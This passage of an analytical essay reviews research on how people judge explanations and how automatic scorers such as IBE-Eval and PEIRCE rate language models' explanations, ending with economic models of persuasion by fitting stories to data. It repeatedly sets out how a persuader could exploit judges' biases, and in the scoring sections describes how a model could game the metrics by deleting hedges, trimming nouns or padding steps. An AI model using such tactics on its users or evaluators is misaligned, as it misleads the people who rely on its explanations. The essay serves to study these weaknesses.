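Someone going purely by the odds would pick two diseases in every row but the first. The students responded to the odds, and as a group they gave them about the right weight, but they behaved as if they had started out thinking one disease four times as likely as two. The odds had to favour two diseases by roughly four to one before the simpler explanation stopped being the more popular choice. At ten to one, over a third of the students still preferred it, though each percentage in the paper version comes from only 18 students, so that is seven people. The factor of four is estimated from all 144 students, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 6. When the cases were shown on a screen, the factor fell to about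 two.

After the screen version, Lombrozo asked the participants how common each disease was. When the odds were 1:2, those who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19 percent of the population had it, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8 percent. The true figure was about 7 percent. The overestimates appeared only when the simple explanation was unlikely. Lombrozo suggests that people picked the explanation first and then misremembered the evidence.

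In the 2:3 condition, the share of students choosing the single disease fell from 61 to 17 percent when Lombrozo also told them how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had a much smaller effect, with 46 percent still choosing the single disease. Students seem to have relied on simplicity instead of doing the multiplication, although 69 percent of those in the second experiment got a similar calculation right when asked for it directly.

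A persuader who wants a judge to accept one rare cause can therefore quote every base rate accurately without multiplying them. When the possible causes are independent and about equally rare, as in the first row of the table, a person who has no numbers and prefers the single cause will usually be right.

### Broad explanations and unchecked predictions

Read and Marcus-Newhall, in *Explanatory coherence in social explanations* (1993), told people that a woman had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant. The other gave a separate cause for each symptom: she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. People rated the pregnancy explanation higher, whether they were asked how good or how probable each explanation was.

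This result is hard to interpret as evidence that people prefer broad explanations, because the broad explanation was also the simple one and probably the likelier one. Lombrozo notes that Read and Marcus-Newhall had collected people's probability estimates for the three separate causes, and the product of those estimates was always lower than the estimate for the single cause. So the participants had good reason for their choice. A persuader could still exploit such choices by selecting which facts to list. If Cheryl has also had a negative pregnancy test and nobody mentions it, pregnancy still explains everything on the list. Breadth is a reason to believe an explanation when someone other than its author has chosen the facts, or when the list includes the facts that the explanation handles badly.

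When an explanation also covers things that nobody has checked, people's preference reverses. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, set their problems in the world of the novels. In one problem, the spell Delimenta causes lumps and spots, and Homorula causes bumps as well. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Participants judged which spell had caused his lumps.

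Nothing in the problem favours either spell. Both cause lumps, and the remaining symptoms are unknown whichever spell hit him. Yet participants named the narrower spell, here Delimenta, in 72 percent of their answers to such problems and the broader one in 7 percent. The preference persisted when the instructions stated that both spells were equally common and always had their effects. It also appeared in medical problems, where the unknown symptom was a blood test result that had not come back from the lab. In those problems, the ratings hardly changed when the researchers varied how common the two diseases were, from twice as many cases of the narrow one to twice as many of the broad one.

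The latent scope bias is a preference for narrow explanations, meaning those that predict fewer unobserved effects. Its strength is disputed. Stephan (2023) ran six experiments with 2,200 people and found a less robust bias, which depended on the wording of the question and on whether people would expect to have noticed the missing evidence. Only a fraction of participants seemed to be reasoning fallaciously. Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in *The latent scope bias* with a review of 44 studies, most of which found the preference. The 44 included two new experiments of their own, in which people could type any answer. In those, 55 and 62 percent of answers favoured the narrow explanation, and about a third declined to choose, which is the correct response. Khemlani and colleagues concede that the bias varies a lot from person to person. The bias looks real, but experiments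 that force a choice between two answers probably exaggerate it, because participants can't say "I can't tell".

Stephan's point about noticing also shows when the preference makes sense. Suppose a disease always causes bumps, and a doctor would spot them four times out of five. If the doctor looks and reports no bumps, the odds shift by a factor of five towards a disease that doesn't cause them. If nobody has looked, the odds shouldn't shift at all.

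These results give a persuader a reason to leave out anything the judge hasn't yet checked. That is unfortunate, because one of the better tests of an explanation is whether it fits a fact its author didn't have, and an explanation that makes no unchecked predictions can't be tested this way. The participants were penalizing the explanation that gave them more ways to find out whether it was wrong.

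### When people prefer more causes

People often prefer complicated explanations when the subject isn't an invented disease. In one experiment, 235 participants each rated one of 24 explanations of topics in history, public health, law and social policy. The explanations came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain accounts of difficult subjects. Explanations that seemed more complex got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.49), as did those with more separate root causes (0.64). The experimenters suggested that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

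Overall quality correlated even more strongly with how well the parts fitted together (0.82) and how well written the explanation seemed (0.79). These are only correlations across 24 texts, and a reader who likes an explanation may rate everything about it generously. But good writing has no bearing on whether an explanation is true, and it is the quality that a language model can supply most easily.

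Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer a way to reconcile these results with Lombrozo's. They propose that people use two opposing rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a rough sign that an explanation was probable to begin with (a high prior, in Bayes' rule) and complexity as a rough sign that it fits the evidence well (a high likelihood).

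In their example, a plane crashed because either the landing system failed or the wings and the engine both did. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the failures are independent, the single failure starts out 1,000 times as probable as the double one. But witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. If a landing-system failure has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing both the crash and the smoke, while the double failure is certain to produce both, the odds of the single failure against the double one become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10. The more complicated explanation is now ten times as probable as the simple one.

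On Zorg, adding a second disease could not improve the explanation's fit, because Tritchet's syndrome *always* causes both symptoms. Most things that people want explained aren't like that. In Johnson and colleagues' experiments, the preference for simple explanations was weaker when causes produced their effects only some of the time, and weaker for social events than for physical ones. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, an experiment with 544 adults, found that the preference also depended on how causes and effects were arranged. It was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as on Zorg. It was modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. Asking why a law passed or a neighbourhood declined is very different from asking about Treda's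 minttels, so it isn't surprising that readers of the Reddit explanations wanted more causes.

The cue people use to judge fit can mislead them, as can the cue for prior probability. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier work in which people drawing curves through scattered points chose overly complicated ones and believed these ran closer to the points even when they didn't. A persuader can exploit this by adding causes that each sound plausible and together make the outcome seem inevitable. But if five independent claims are each 80 percent likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 33 percent.

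Adding a cause to an explanation is justified when it improves the fit to the evidence by more than it lowers the explanation's prior probability. If a cause is present one time in ten, the evidence must be more than nine times as probable with it as without it. Hardly anyone does this calculation for a verbal explanation, so a persuader can offer one cause or many, depending on what suits the question, such as one for a mechanical failure and many for a political one.

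### Agreement with what people already believe

Coherence with prior belief has the largest measured effect of the virtues in this section, at least on political subjects. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments that Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann published in *Cognition*. Participants first said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. Then they rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

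People could tell good arguments from bad ones. But in the first experiment, an argument's agreement with the reader's beliefs affected its rating roughly three times as much as its quality did. The result held in the second experiment, where half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, in case the opening questions had suggested that beliefs were supposed to matter.

The "three times" figure depends on how bad the bad arguments were. In a related experiment, reported in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 people rate arguments on a six-point scale. Ratings were 1.95 points higher when people completely agreed with an argument's side than when they completely disagreed, and 1.45 points higher for good arguments than for appeals to authority. The comparison is therefore between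 the full range of belief and the gap between two kinds of argument that the researchers wrote. With weaker bad arguments, the second number would presumably grow and the ratio would shrink, though the effect of belief is large either way.

The same experiment tested coherence within an argument. The researchers wrote inconsistent arguments that made a point for the conclusion, then one against it, then another for it. In one, the case for legal abortion was interrupted by a warning that abortion treats human lives as disposable. Readers rated these arguments 0.79 points below good ones, but 0.66 points above appeals to authority. This fits poorly with the Reddit result, where internal coherence predicted quality better than almost anything else. Perhaps readers value the impression that the parts fit together but don't check carefully whether they do.

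Hedrih reports that in the *Cognition* article, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the inconsistent argument on each topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning readers preferred the left-leaning version and right-leaning readers preferred the right-leaning one, although the two versions presented nearly identical evidence.

People may accept agreeable arguments partly because they spend less time examining them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer scrutinizing arguments that went against their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. A persuader who knows a judge's opinions can exploit this by attaching a false claim to a conclusion the judge already likes, or by presenting the claim as another example of something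 the judge has long suspected.

It can still be rational to rely on prior beliefs. If a thermometer reads 45 degrees Celsius in Oslo in January, a sensible person suspects the thermometer. It's similarly fair to suspect a premise in an argument whose conclusion one has strong reason to think false. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* makes roughly the right distinction. Testing new claims against old beliefs often makes sense when the beliefs rest on plenty of reliable sources, but it is suspect when people are protecting a belief because it makes them feel good or is part of their identity. When someone is trying to persuade them, the old beliefs also mustn't have come from the persuader.

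### The feeling of understanding

Simplicity, breadth and coherence all help to make people feel that they understand something, but that feeling is a poor measure of how much they understand. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent for film plots and for procedures that people carry out themselves.

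One reason they gave is that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake what they see for knowledge in their heads. Another is that people seldom have to explain such things, so they seldom discover that they can't. The experiments measured people's confidence in knowledge they already thought they had, and nobody gave them a false explanation of how a device works. It seems likely that a smooth explanation from somebody else produces the same illusion, but the experiments don't show this. To produce it, a persuader would need only to name the parts and leave out how one moves the next. Readers have better reason to trust their feeling of understanding when they can fill in those steps without looking back at the text.

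In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested how people judge explanations written by somebody else. They took real psychological findings and wrote a good explanation and a bad one for each. The bad ones mostly restated the finding. They then made a second version of every explanation by adding a remark about the brain that had no bearing on the logic. For instance, one finding was that people tend to assume that others know what they themselves know. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which just restates the finding. The added remark mentioned brain scans and circuits in the frontal lobes.

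Readers without training found the bad explanations considerably more satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. Students in an introductory neuroscience course did too, but experts didn't. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), which Deans-Browne and colleagues cite, found that people also prefer explanations in other sciences when they contain irrelevant information about more fundamental processes. In ordinary scientific writing, this preference probably does little harm, since authors who bring in a lower level usually do so because it explains something. A reader can check this by deleting the technical sentence and seeing whether the explanation works equally well without it.

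In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question enough. They need some such signal because nobody has time to investigate everything. It usually works, because things tend to feel clear after someone has understood them. But anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get a person to stop inquiring before they have looked where the mistake is. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a ready explanation for everything, and the simple scores and rankings that institutions use in place of messier judgments.

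The experiments support parts of Nguyen's argument. They show that people overestimate their understanding and that irrelevant material can make an explanation more satisfying. But none of them measured whether the feeling of clarity makes people stop looking, which is the step the argument most needs. Edwards and Smith come closest, since their participants spent less time on arguments they agreed with, but agreeing with an argument isn't the same as finding it clear. A direct test would give people an explanation, vary only how clear it feels, and count how many further questions they ask.

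Nguyen's remedy is to treat too much clarity as a warning, much as people have learned to be wary of food engineered to be irresistible. This could help against persuaders who make their explanations too clear, but a persuader who adapts can get around it by making an explanation slightly messier, just as it could get around a fixed rule of distrusting simple explanations. Rozenblit and Keil's written test is harder to get around, because a reader who has received only names and a sense of order will have nothing to write down. The test exposes an empty explanation but not a detailed false one, which people can learn and repeat as easily as a true one.

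## Scoring language models' explanations by simplicity and coherence

People wrote the explanations in those psychology experiments, and the virtues could be worse guides when a language model does the writing. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that they are, because training rewards text that people find compelling, so models produce explanations that are lovely, in Lipton's sense, but not necessarily likely. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had already tested a similar idea in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, using a scoring program called IBE-Eval.

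### How IBE-Eval scores an explanation

Dalal and colleagues took questions with two possible answers from two public collections, COPA and E-CARE. In one, a balloon expanded either because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. They had GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 explain how each answer could be right, so each model had to defend one wrong answer per question. Each explanation consisted of a chain of if-then steps ("if someone blows into a balloon, it can inflate"), the assumption behind each step, and a summary.

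IBE-Eval measures four things in each explanation.

- **Consistency** is whether the conclusion follows logically from the steps. GPT-3.5 translates them into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver tries to build a proof. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0.
- **Parsimony**, or simplicity, is a pair of counts. Proof depth is the number of if-then rules in the proof, which is two for blowing up the balloon. Concept drift is the number of nouns that appear in the explanation but not in the question or the answer.
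- **Coherence** is how well each "then" follows from its "if". A model trained to compare sentences scores how strongly the first implies the second and how strongly it contradicts it. IBE-Eval subtracts one from the other and averages over the steps.
- **Uncertainty** is how much the text hedges, with words like "might" and "probably". A model trained on people's ratings of scientific statements does the scoring.

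Uncertainty concerns how confident the writer sounds, so it isn't an explanatory virtue. Coherence also has a narrow meaning, because the program evaluates one step at a time.

A linear regression combines the measurements:

score = w₀ + w₁·consistency + w₂·depth + w₃·drift + w₄·coherence + w₅·uncertainty

Dalal and colleagues fitted the weights on separate training questions, marking explanations of correct answers 1 and the rest 0. IBE-Eval scores each explanation on its own and picks the answer with the higher score. (One oddity is that an explanation whose proof fails gets a depth of zero, which on its face is the simplest possible result.)

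### What separated right answers from wrong ones

The table averages the results over the three models and both collections. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the features above it added |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 53% | 53% |
| Proof depth | 60% | 60% |
| Concept drift | 61% | 67% |
| Coherence | 60% | 71% |
| Uncertainty | 62% | 73% |

The best single result was 77 percent, for GPT-3.5's explanations of COPA questions. The average of 73 percent means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring explanation is right, slightly better than the 2 to 1 assumed for simplicity in the earlier calculation. When asked directly which explanation was more plausible, GPT-3.5 averaged only 54 percent.

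Consistency barely helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the models could construct a valid proof for either about equally often. Explanations of wrong answers averaged 6 percent more proof steps and 10 percent more new nouns, and they had weaker steps and more hedging. The extra hedging may just reflect which answer the model rejected, since the same prompt asked it to choose between them. If so, the hedging score would fail whenever a model confidently chose the wrong answer.

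Two authors also judged 100 pairs of explanations without seeing the questions, and picked the right one 96 percent of the time on COPA and 91 percent on E-CARE. They hardly needed the virtues, because the explanations concerned common knowledge, such as what happens to a pricked balloon. IBE-Eval's scores correlated with human judgment at 0.64, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.31 for GPT-3.5 as a judge. But because the human judges were nearly always right, the correlation can't show whether the score follows what people like or what is true. Testing that would require questions the judges couldn't answer for themselves.

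### A cat, a bird and a worm

In *PEIRCE*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) built three of these measures into a larger tool and tried them on 20 COPA questions with GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o. One question says that a cat chased a bird and asks whether the bird then flew away or caught a worm. In GPT-4o's explanation for flying away, the bird perceives a threat, takes evasive action and leaves the area. In its explanation for catching a worm, the bird is startled, stops foraging, "may inadvertently" come across other food, and catches a worm.

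| | Flew away | Caught a worm |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| New concepts (fewer is better) | 6 | 9 |
| Uncertainty (lower is better) | 1.03 | 2.33 |

PEIRCE takes a majority vote of the three measures, and flying away wins on all three. The scores are meaningful only for comparing explanations within a pair, though. For example, GPT-3.5's explanation for the worm introduced only 2 new concepts, fewer than GPT-4o's explanation for the right answer.

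The explanation for the worm is easy to rewrite so that it scores better: "If a cat chases a bird, the bird lands on the ground. If the bird lands on the ground, it catches a worm." The only new noun is "ground", and the hedges are gone. This version would beat the right answer on new concepts, with one against six, and almost certainly on uncertainty, so it would win the vote even if it lost on coherence, though it is no more likely to be true than before.

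Nobody had trained the models in either experiment against these scores, so the results are a baseline for explanations that aren't optimized to score well. The baseline is imperfect because GPT-3.5 had already gone through approval training. We can only infer what a model trained on the scores would do. Hedging looks easiest to fake, because the model can simply delete "may". Shorter proofs and fewer nouns look next easiest, and consistency needs no faking. Coherence should be harder to fake because the sentence-comparing model scores each step, but averaging those scores can hide a bad step. If one step scores −0.5, adding three truisms that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.55. Quan and colleagues list training on this kind of feedback as future work.

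### The same signs in newer models

Some of the signs found in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also appear in later systems. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's answer, and give a short reason for each label. A classifier given only the words of the reasons could tell right labels from wrong ones 81 percent of the time. The reasons for wrong labels contained more tentative words and, for most kinds of label, were longer. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found that explanations of wrong predictions also mention more of the evidence against those predictions.

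Some of that 81 percent comes from content rather than style. For example, the word "verbatim" predicts that a "restating" label is correct because repeating a student verbatim is restating. Claude's errors were the hardest to detect, and Ahtisham and colleagues expect wrong reasons to look more like right ones as models become more fluent.

Hedging is a much weaker sign of error when models give their own answers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each in a clear version and a version missing a key detail. The models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones, so a hedge is some evidence of error, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and 40 percent of the answers without one were wrong. The result probably differs from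 IBE-Eval's because Dalal and colleagues made their models defend answers they may not have "believed", whereas these models gave their own answers, as chatbots usually do.

An explanation can also be coherent when the answer is wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a red herring to questions on a graduate economics exam lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on one type of problem, but the explanations remained as good and as coherent as before.

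Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, find the simplest explanation in puzzles about invented worlds. The models often explained every observation but made more assumptions than they needed. Sun and Saparov measure simplicity by how many times each assumption is used on average, compared with the simplest solution. In their example, the simplest solution has three assumptions, each used three times. A more complicated one replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five assumptions are used ten times in total, an average of two each instead of three, so it scores 2/3.

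This is much harder to fake than a low noun count, because the puzzle fixes the vocabulary, so a writer can't hide five assumptions under one name. Unfortunately, ordinary explanations have no fixed vocabulary.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Dalal and colleagues left out one criterion, whether an explanation is hard to vary, which they thought would be difficult to compute. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that every detail of a good explanation helps account for the facts, so changing one spoils the fit. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) describes how Deutsch also thinks this property gives a theory its "reach", or success beyond the data it started from.

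Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the idea a formula. They work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computations inside neural networks. Researchers in the field have trouble choosing between explanations. For example, two teams gave contradictory explanations of how the same network solved the same task. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework collects criteria for such choices from four schools of philosophy. Many are already familiar, including simplicity, consistency and the terms of Wojtowicz and DeDeo's derivation. The framework adds fruitfulness (success on data the explanation's author didn't have), falsifiability, appeal to general laws, and being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important.

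They borrow Deutsch's example of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades each year. The myth predicts that winter arrives everywhere at once, which is false because Australia has winter during Greece's summer. But it was a poor explanation even before anyone checked, because a story about other gods with other quarrels would predict the same thing. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year, and without the tilt there would be no seasons.

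The formula gives each explanation E a score,

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity. E counts as hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score, which makes E a local maximum. If k is in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, an edit that adds three bits has to make the data more than 2³ = 8 times as probable to be worth making.

The formula penalizes details that a writer could delete, but it only partly captures Deutsch's point. Replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves both terms unchanged, so the myth gets no penalty for having interchangeable characters. Requiring every edit to worsen the score would fix that, but it would also rule out every explanation, because swapping in an equally short synonym changes neither term.

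Ayonrinde and Jaburi also offer a measure of how ad hoc an added assumption H is, P(H) − P(H | E, B), where B is background knowledge. It has a similar gap, because the most absurd assumptions can't score much above zero. Suppose a defender of the myth says that Demeter's sadness chills one hemisphere at a time. If the prior probability of that is one in a million, its score can't exceed one in a million.

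### Whether a persuader could pass the test

Used informally, the test does catch the improved worm story. Landing on the ground would explain a beetle or a seed just as well as a worm, though the perceived threat would not explain flying towards the cat. Cutting nouns and hedges doesn't help the story pass, because the test concerns what else the story could explain. The story of the faked midnight snack has the same flaw, since it would have explained a pizza box on the kitchen table equally well.

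So the test would probably resist a persuader better than IBE-Eval's features do, though only a training experiment could settle this. One weakness is that the judge has to know what would follow if a detail were different. A judge who doesn't understand the geometry can't tell that the seasons depend on Earth's tilt, and a persuader can always claim that every detail is essential.

The formula is weaker still, because it uses only data the explainer already has. A persuader could fit a false explanation to those data and trim it until no small edit improves it. That explanation would be only a local maximum, and a completely different one could be true. The test can also reject a correct explanation. A full record of a neural network's computations correctly explains its output, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it isn't hard to vary, because slightly changing a single weight usually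 has almost no effect.

Fruitfulness is safer, since a persuader can't fit an explanation to data it hasn't seen. *GEAR* (2025) scores sets of hypotheses partly on whether they make meaningful predictions about new inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly tests whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour help another model predict what it will do. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. A well-written explanation that doesn't improve predictions scores nothing on this test. But a model can score well even when its answers are wrong, if it accurately describes how it reaches them.

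## Advisers who fit a story to data everyone can see

Financial advisers, lawyers and political campaigners write explanations to persuade, often about facts their audience already knows, whereas the explanations that IBE-Eval scored were not written to get high scores. American presidential candidates who do badly in Iowa, the first state to vote, have a saying for their donors: "They pick corn in Iowa and presidents in New Hampshire." The donors know the Iowa result, so the saying changes only what they conclude from it.

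*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents an economic theory of this kind of persuasion. The persuader offers an interpretation of the data, called a model, without adding or hiding any facts. The listener judges the model only by how well it fits the data.

### The rule for adopting a story

Let h be the record that everyone can see, and let ω be what the receiver wants to know, such as how good a fund is. The receiver starts with prior beliefs μ₀(ω). A model m assigns the record a probability π_m(h | ω) for each possible ω, and its overall fit is the average of these, weighted by the prior:

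Pr(h | m) = Σ π_m(h | ω) μ₀(ω)

The receiver already has a default model d, and switches to the persuader's model if

Pr(h | m) ≥ Pr(h | d).

After that, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule as though the chosen model were certainly right.

The receiver is a careful Bayesian except when choosing a model. The receiver has no prior over models, so a strange story and a sensible one start out equal. The receiver also ignores what the persuader stands to gain and the fact that the persuader saw the data before choosing a story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can't invent models themselves, and compare them to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it.

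### A fund with seven years of results

A fund's record over seven years is success, failure, success, failure, failure, success, success. An investor wants to know how likely a success is next year, and begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable. If the rate never changes, a particular sequence with s successes and f failures has probability

s! f! / (s + f + 1)!

With four successes (s) and three failures (f), that is 1/280. The forecast for next year is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2) = 5/9, or 56 percent.

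An adviser who earns a commission on the fund now tells the investor that everything changed two years ago, so the first five years had one success rate and the last two have another. Under this story, the first five years, with two successes and three failures, have probability 1/60, and the last two, both successes, have probability 1/3, which gives the whole record probability 1/180. That makes the record 1.56 times as probable as it is under a constant rate, so the investor adopts the story and raises the forecast to 3/4.

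The adviser didn't get this result just by adding a parameter, because the formula averages over all possible success rates and so penalizes a second rate. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, two failures in a row have probability 1/3 if one rate governs both years, but only 1/4 if each year has its own. The Akaike criterion also penalizes complexity. But the formula has no penalty for the choice of date, which the adviser could put in any of six places.

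| Change comes after year | Probability of the record | Fit compared with no change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/280 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/360 | 0.78 | 57% |
| 3 | 1/360 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 4 | 1/360 | 0.78 | 60% |
| 5 | 1/180 | 1.56 | 75% |
| 6 | 1/280 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Place not named in advance | about 1/285 | 0.98 | 62% |

Only one of the six dates fits the record better than a constant rate. The last row gives the average over the six dates, which is the fit of the claim "there was one change, at some point". That claim fits 0.98 times as well as no change, so the record is very slight evidence *against* a change. The adviser's whole advantage came from choosing the date after seeing the data, just as a persuader gains by picking the best of several false explanations. If the adviser had named the date before seeing any results, the factor of 1.56 would have been evidence for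 a change.

Making the persuader speak first is therefore an obvious remedy, but a persuader can get around it by offering several stories. Chiara Aina's *Tailored Stories* (2024), which followed Schwartzstein and Sunderam's work, studies persuaders who must anticipate data that haven't arrived yet. Such an adviser could describe all six possible changes in advance and invite the investor to keep whichever turns out to fit, leaving the investor to make the selection the adviser would otherwise have made. Speaking first protects the investor only if the adviser has to commit to one story, or if the investor takes into account how many stories the adviser offered.

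### Why a better fit moves beliefs less

The rule does limit what a persuader can achieve. Bayes' rule gives the receiver's new belief in ω as π_m(h | ω) μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | m). Since no probability exceeds 1, the new belief can be at most 1 / Pr(h | m) times the old one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam define movement as the largest factor by which any belief grows, and prove that for the best-fitting story that leads to a given belief,

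fit = 1 / movement.

A story that fits the data well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change beliefs much, so a story that changes beliefs a lot has to fit the data badly.

In their example, an investor, Pat, thinks that 20 percent of managed funds are good, and that good funds have a high return in three years out of four and bad funds in one year out of four. One fund had a high return last year. Pat would have given that a 35 percent chance, and now thinks the fund is 43 percent likely to be good, but will buy only if that probability reaches 50 percent.

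A greedy broker might claim that only good funds have high returns, which would make Pat certain the fund is good if Pat believed it. But under that story a high return had only a 20 percent chance, lower than the 35 percent under Pat's own view, so Pat rejects the story. The broker does best by claiming that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75 percent of the time. That story matches Pat's 35 percent and raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57 percent, which is enough for a sale. If Pat had started by thinking that only 10 percent of funds were good, no story about last year's return would have led to a sale.

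The broker can change Pat's beliefs more when the data are surprising. Suppose the fund's return was so high that Pat's own view gave it a 7 percent chance. The broker can then claim that good funds always have such returns and other funds never do. This claim gives the return a 20 percent chance, so it fits the data better than Pat's view, and Pat becomes certain that the fund is good.

### When the truth fits badly

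If a process is mostly luck, the true account of it gives a low probability to whatever happens, so a false account can easily fit the data better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. They stipulate that the entrepreneur's chance of success never changed. Under that true account, the record has a probability of 1.7 percent, and the next company has a 57 percent chance of success. Under the false account that the entrepreneur improved after the second failure, those figures rise to 8.3 percent and 80 percent. An investor who hears both accounts and chooses the one that better fits the record will therefore choose the false one.

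How far the persuader can mislead the investor depends on which stories the investor will consider. If the investor will consider any story, the persuader can raise the forecast to 99 percent by claiming, in effect, that the very best entrepreneurs always produce exactly this record and nobody else does. Few real investors would accept that. But even when Schwartzstein and Sunderam allowed only stories of the form "just the last K results matter", their simulations showed that longer records helped the persuader, who had more starting points to choose from. More data limits a persuader only if the receiver already knows how to interpret it.

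Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the theory to *Good to Great*, a 2001 business book by Jim Collins that was still a bestseller 15 years later. Collins picked 11 companies that had gone from ordinary results to 15 years of exceptional stock returns, and looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the companies' returns were eight times as probable if something changed at the moment of the "leap" as if nothing did. This isn't surprising, since Collins chose the companies for their returns after the leap. Over the nearly two decades that followed, the 11 companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the story of a leap fits 25 percent worse than the story that nothing changed.

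Receivers could protect themselves by demanding a better fit from persuaders with something to gain. If they required a story to fit the data twice as well as the default, the adviser's story, which fits 1.56 times as well, would fail, but the entrepreneur's, which fits five times as well, would still pass. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that such scepticism makes receivers respond less to data in general, even when someone has interpreted it correctly. It may therefore backfire, and some misleading stories would still succeed.

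### Two persuaders and one record

In this theory, a second persuader can't expose the first one's tricks by criticizing the story, and can only offer a story that fits the data better. (Debaters in AI debate can at least attack each other's arguments.) If a story leaves the record somewhat surprising, a rival could offer a better fit. The only story a rival can't beat is that the record was bound to happen whatever the truth is, because it gives the data a probability of 1. A receiver who accepts that story learns nothing about the truth from the record.

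Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if one persuader wants the receiver's estimate to be high, another wants it to be low, and the receiver will consider any interpretation, the receiver ends up with the belief they started with. The entrepreneur's investor goes back to 50 percent. This is better than believing 99 percent, but the investor still loses the information in the record of the five companies. By the same reasoning, the jury in a trial would ignore all the evidence that lawyers could interpret in more than one way.

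Competition between advisers can help receivers even less when they consider fewer stories. Suppose the fund's investor will accept only stories in which the rate stays constant or changes once. Of these, a change two years ago fits the data best, so a rival adviser who wants to talk the investor out of the fund has no story that fits better. The investor still forecasts 75 percent after hearing both advisers.

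The theory also gives well-meaning advisers a reason to overfit, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge explanations by their fit. If an adviser tells the entrepreneur's investor the truth, the persuader can still reach 99 percent. An adviser who cares only that the investor ends up with the right forecast can do better with a false story that leads to the same forecast as the truth but fits the record 29 times better. The persuader can then reach at most 76 percent.

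### Advisers and investors in the laboratory

All this rests on the assumption that people choose stories by how well they fit the data. Barron and Fries (2024) tested that assumption in *Narrative Persuasion* by recruiting people online to play advisers and investors. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures from an invented company. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, that the success rate was constant under each executive, and that any rate was equally likely. The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of three numbers: the year of the change, the success rate before it and the success rate after it. The investor then estimated the success rate under the current executive.

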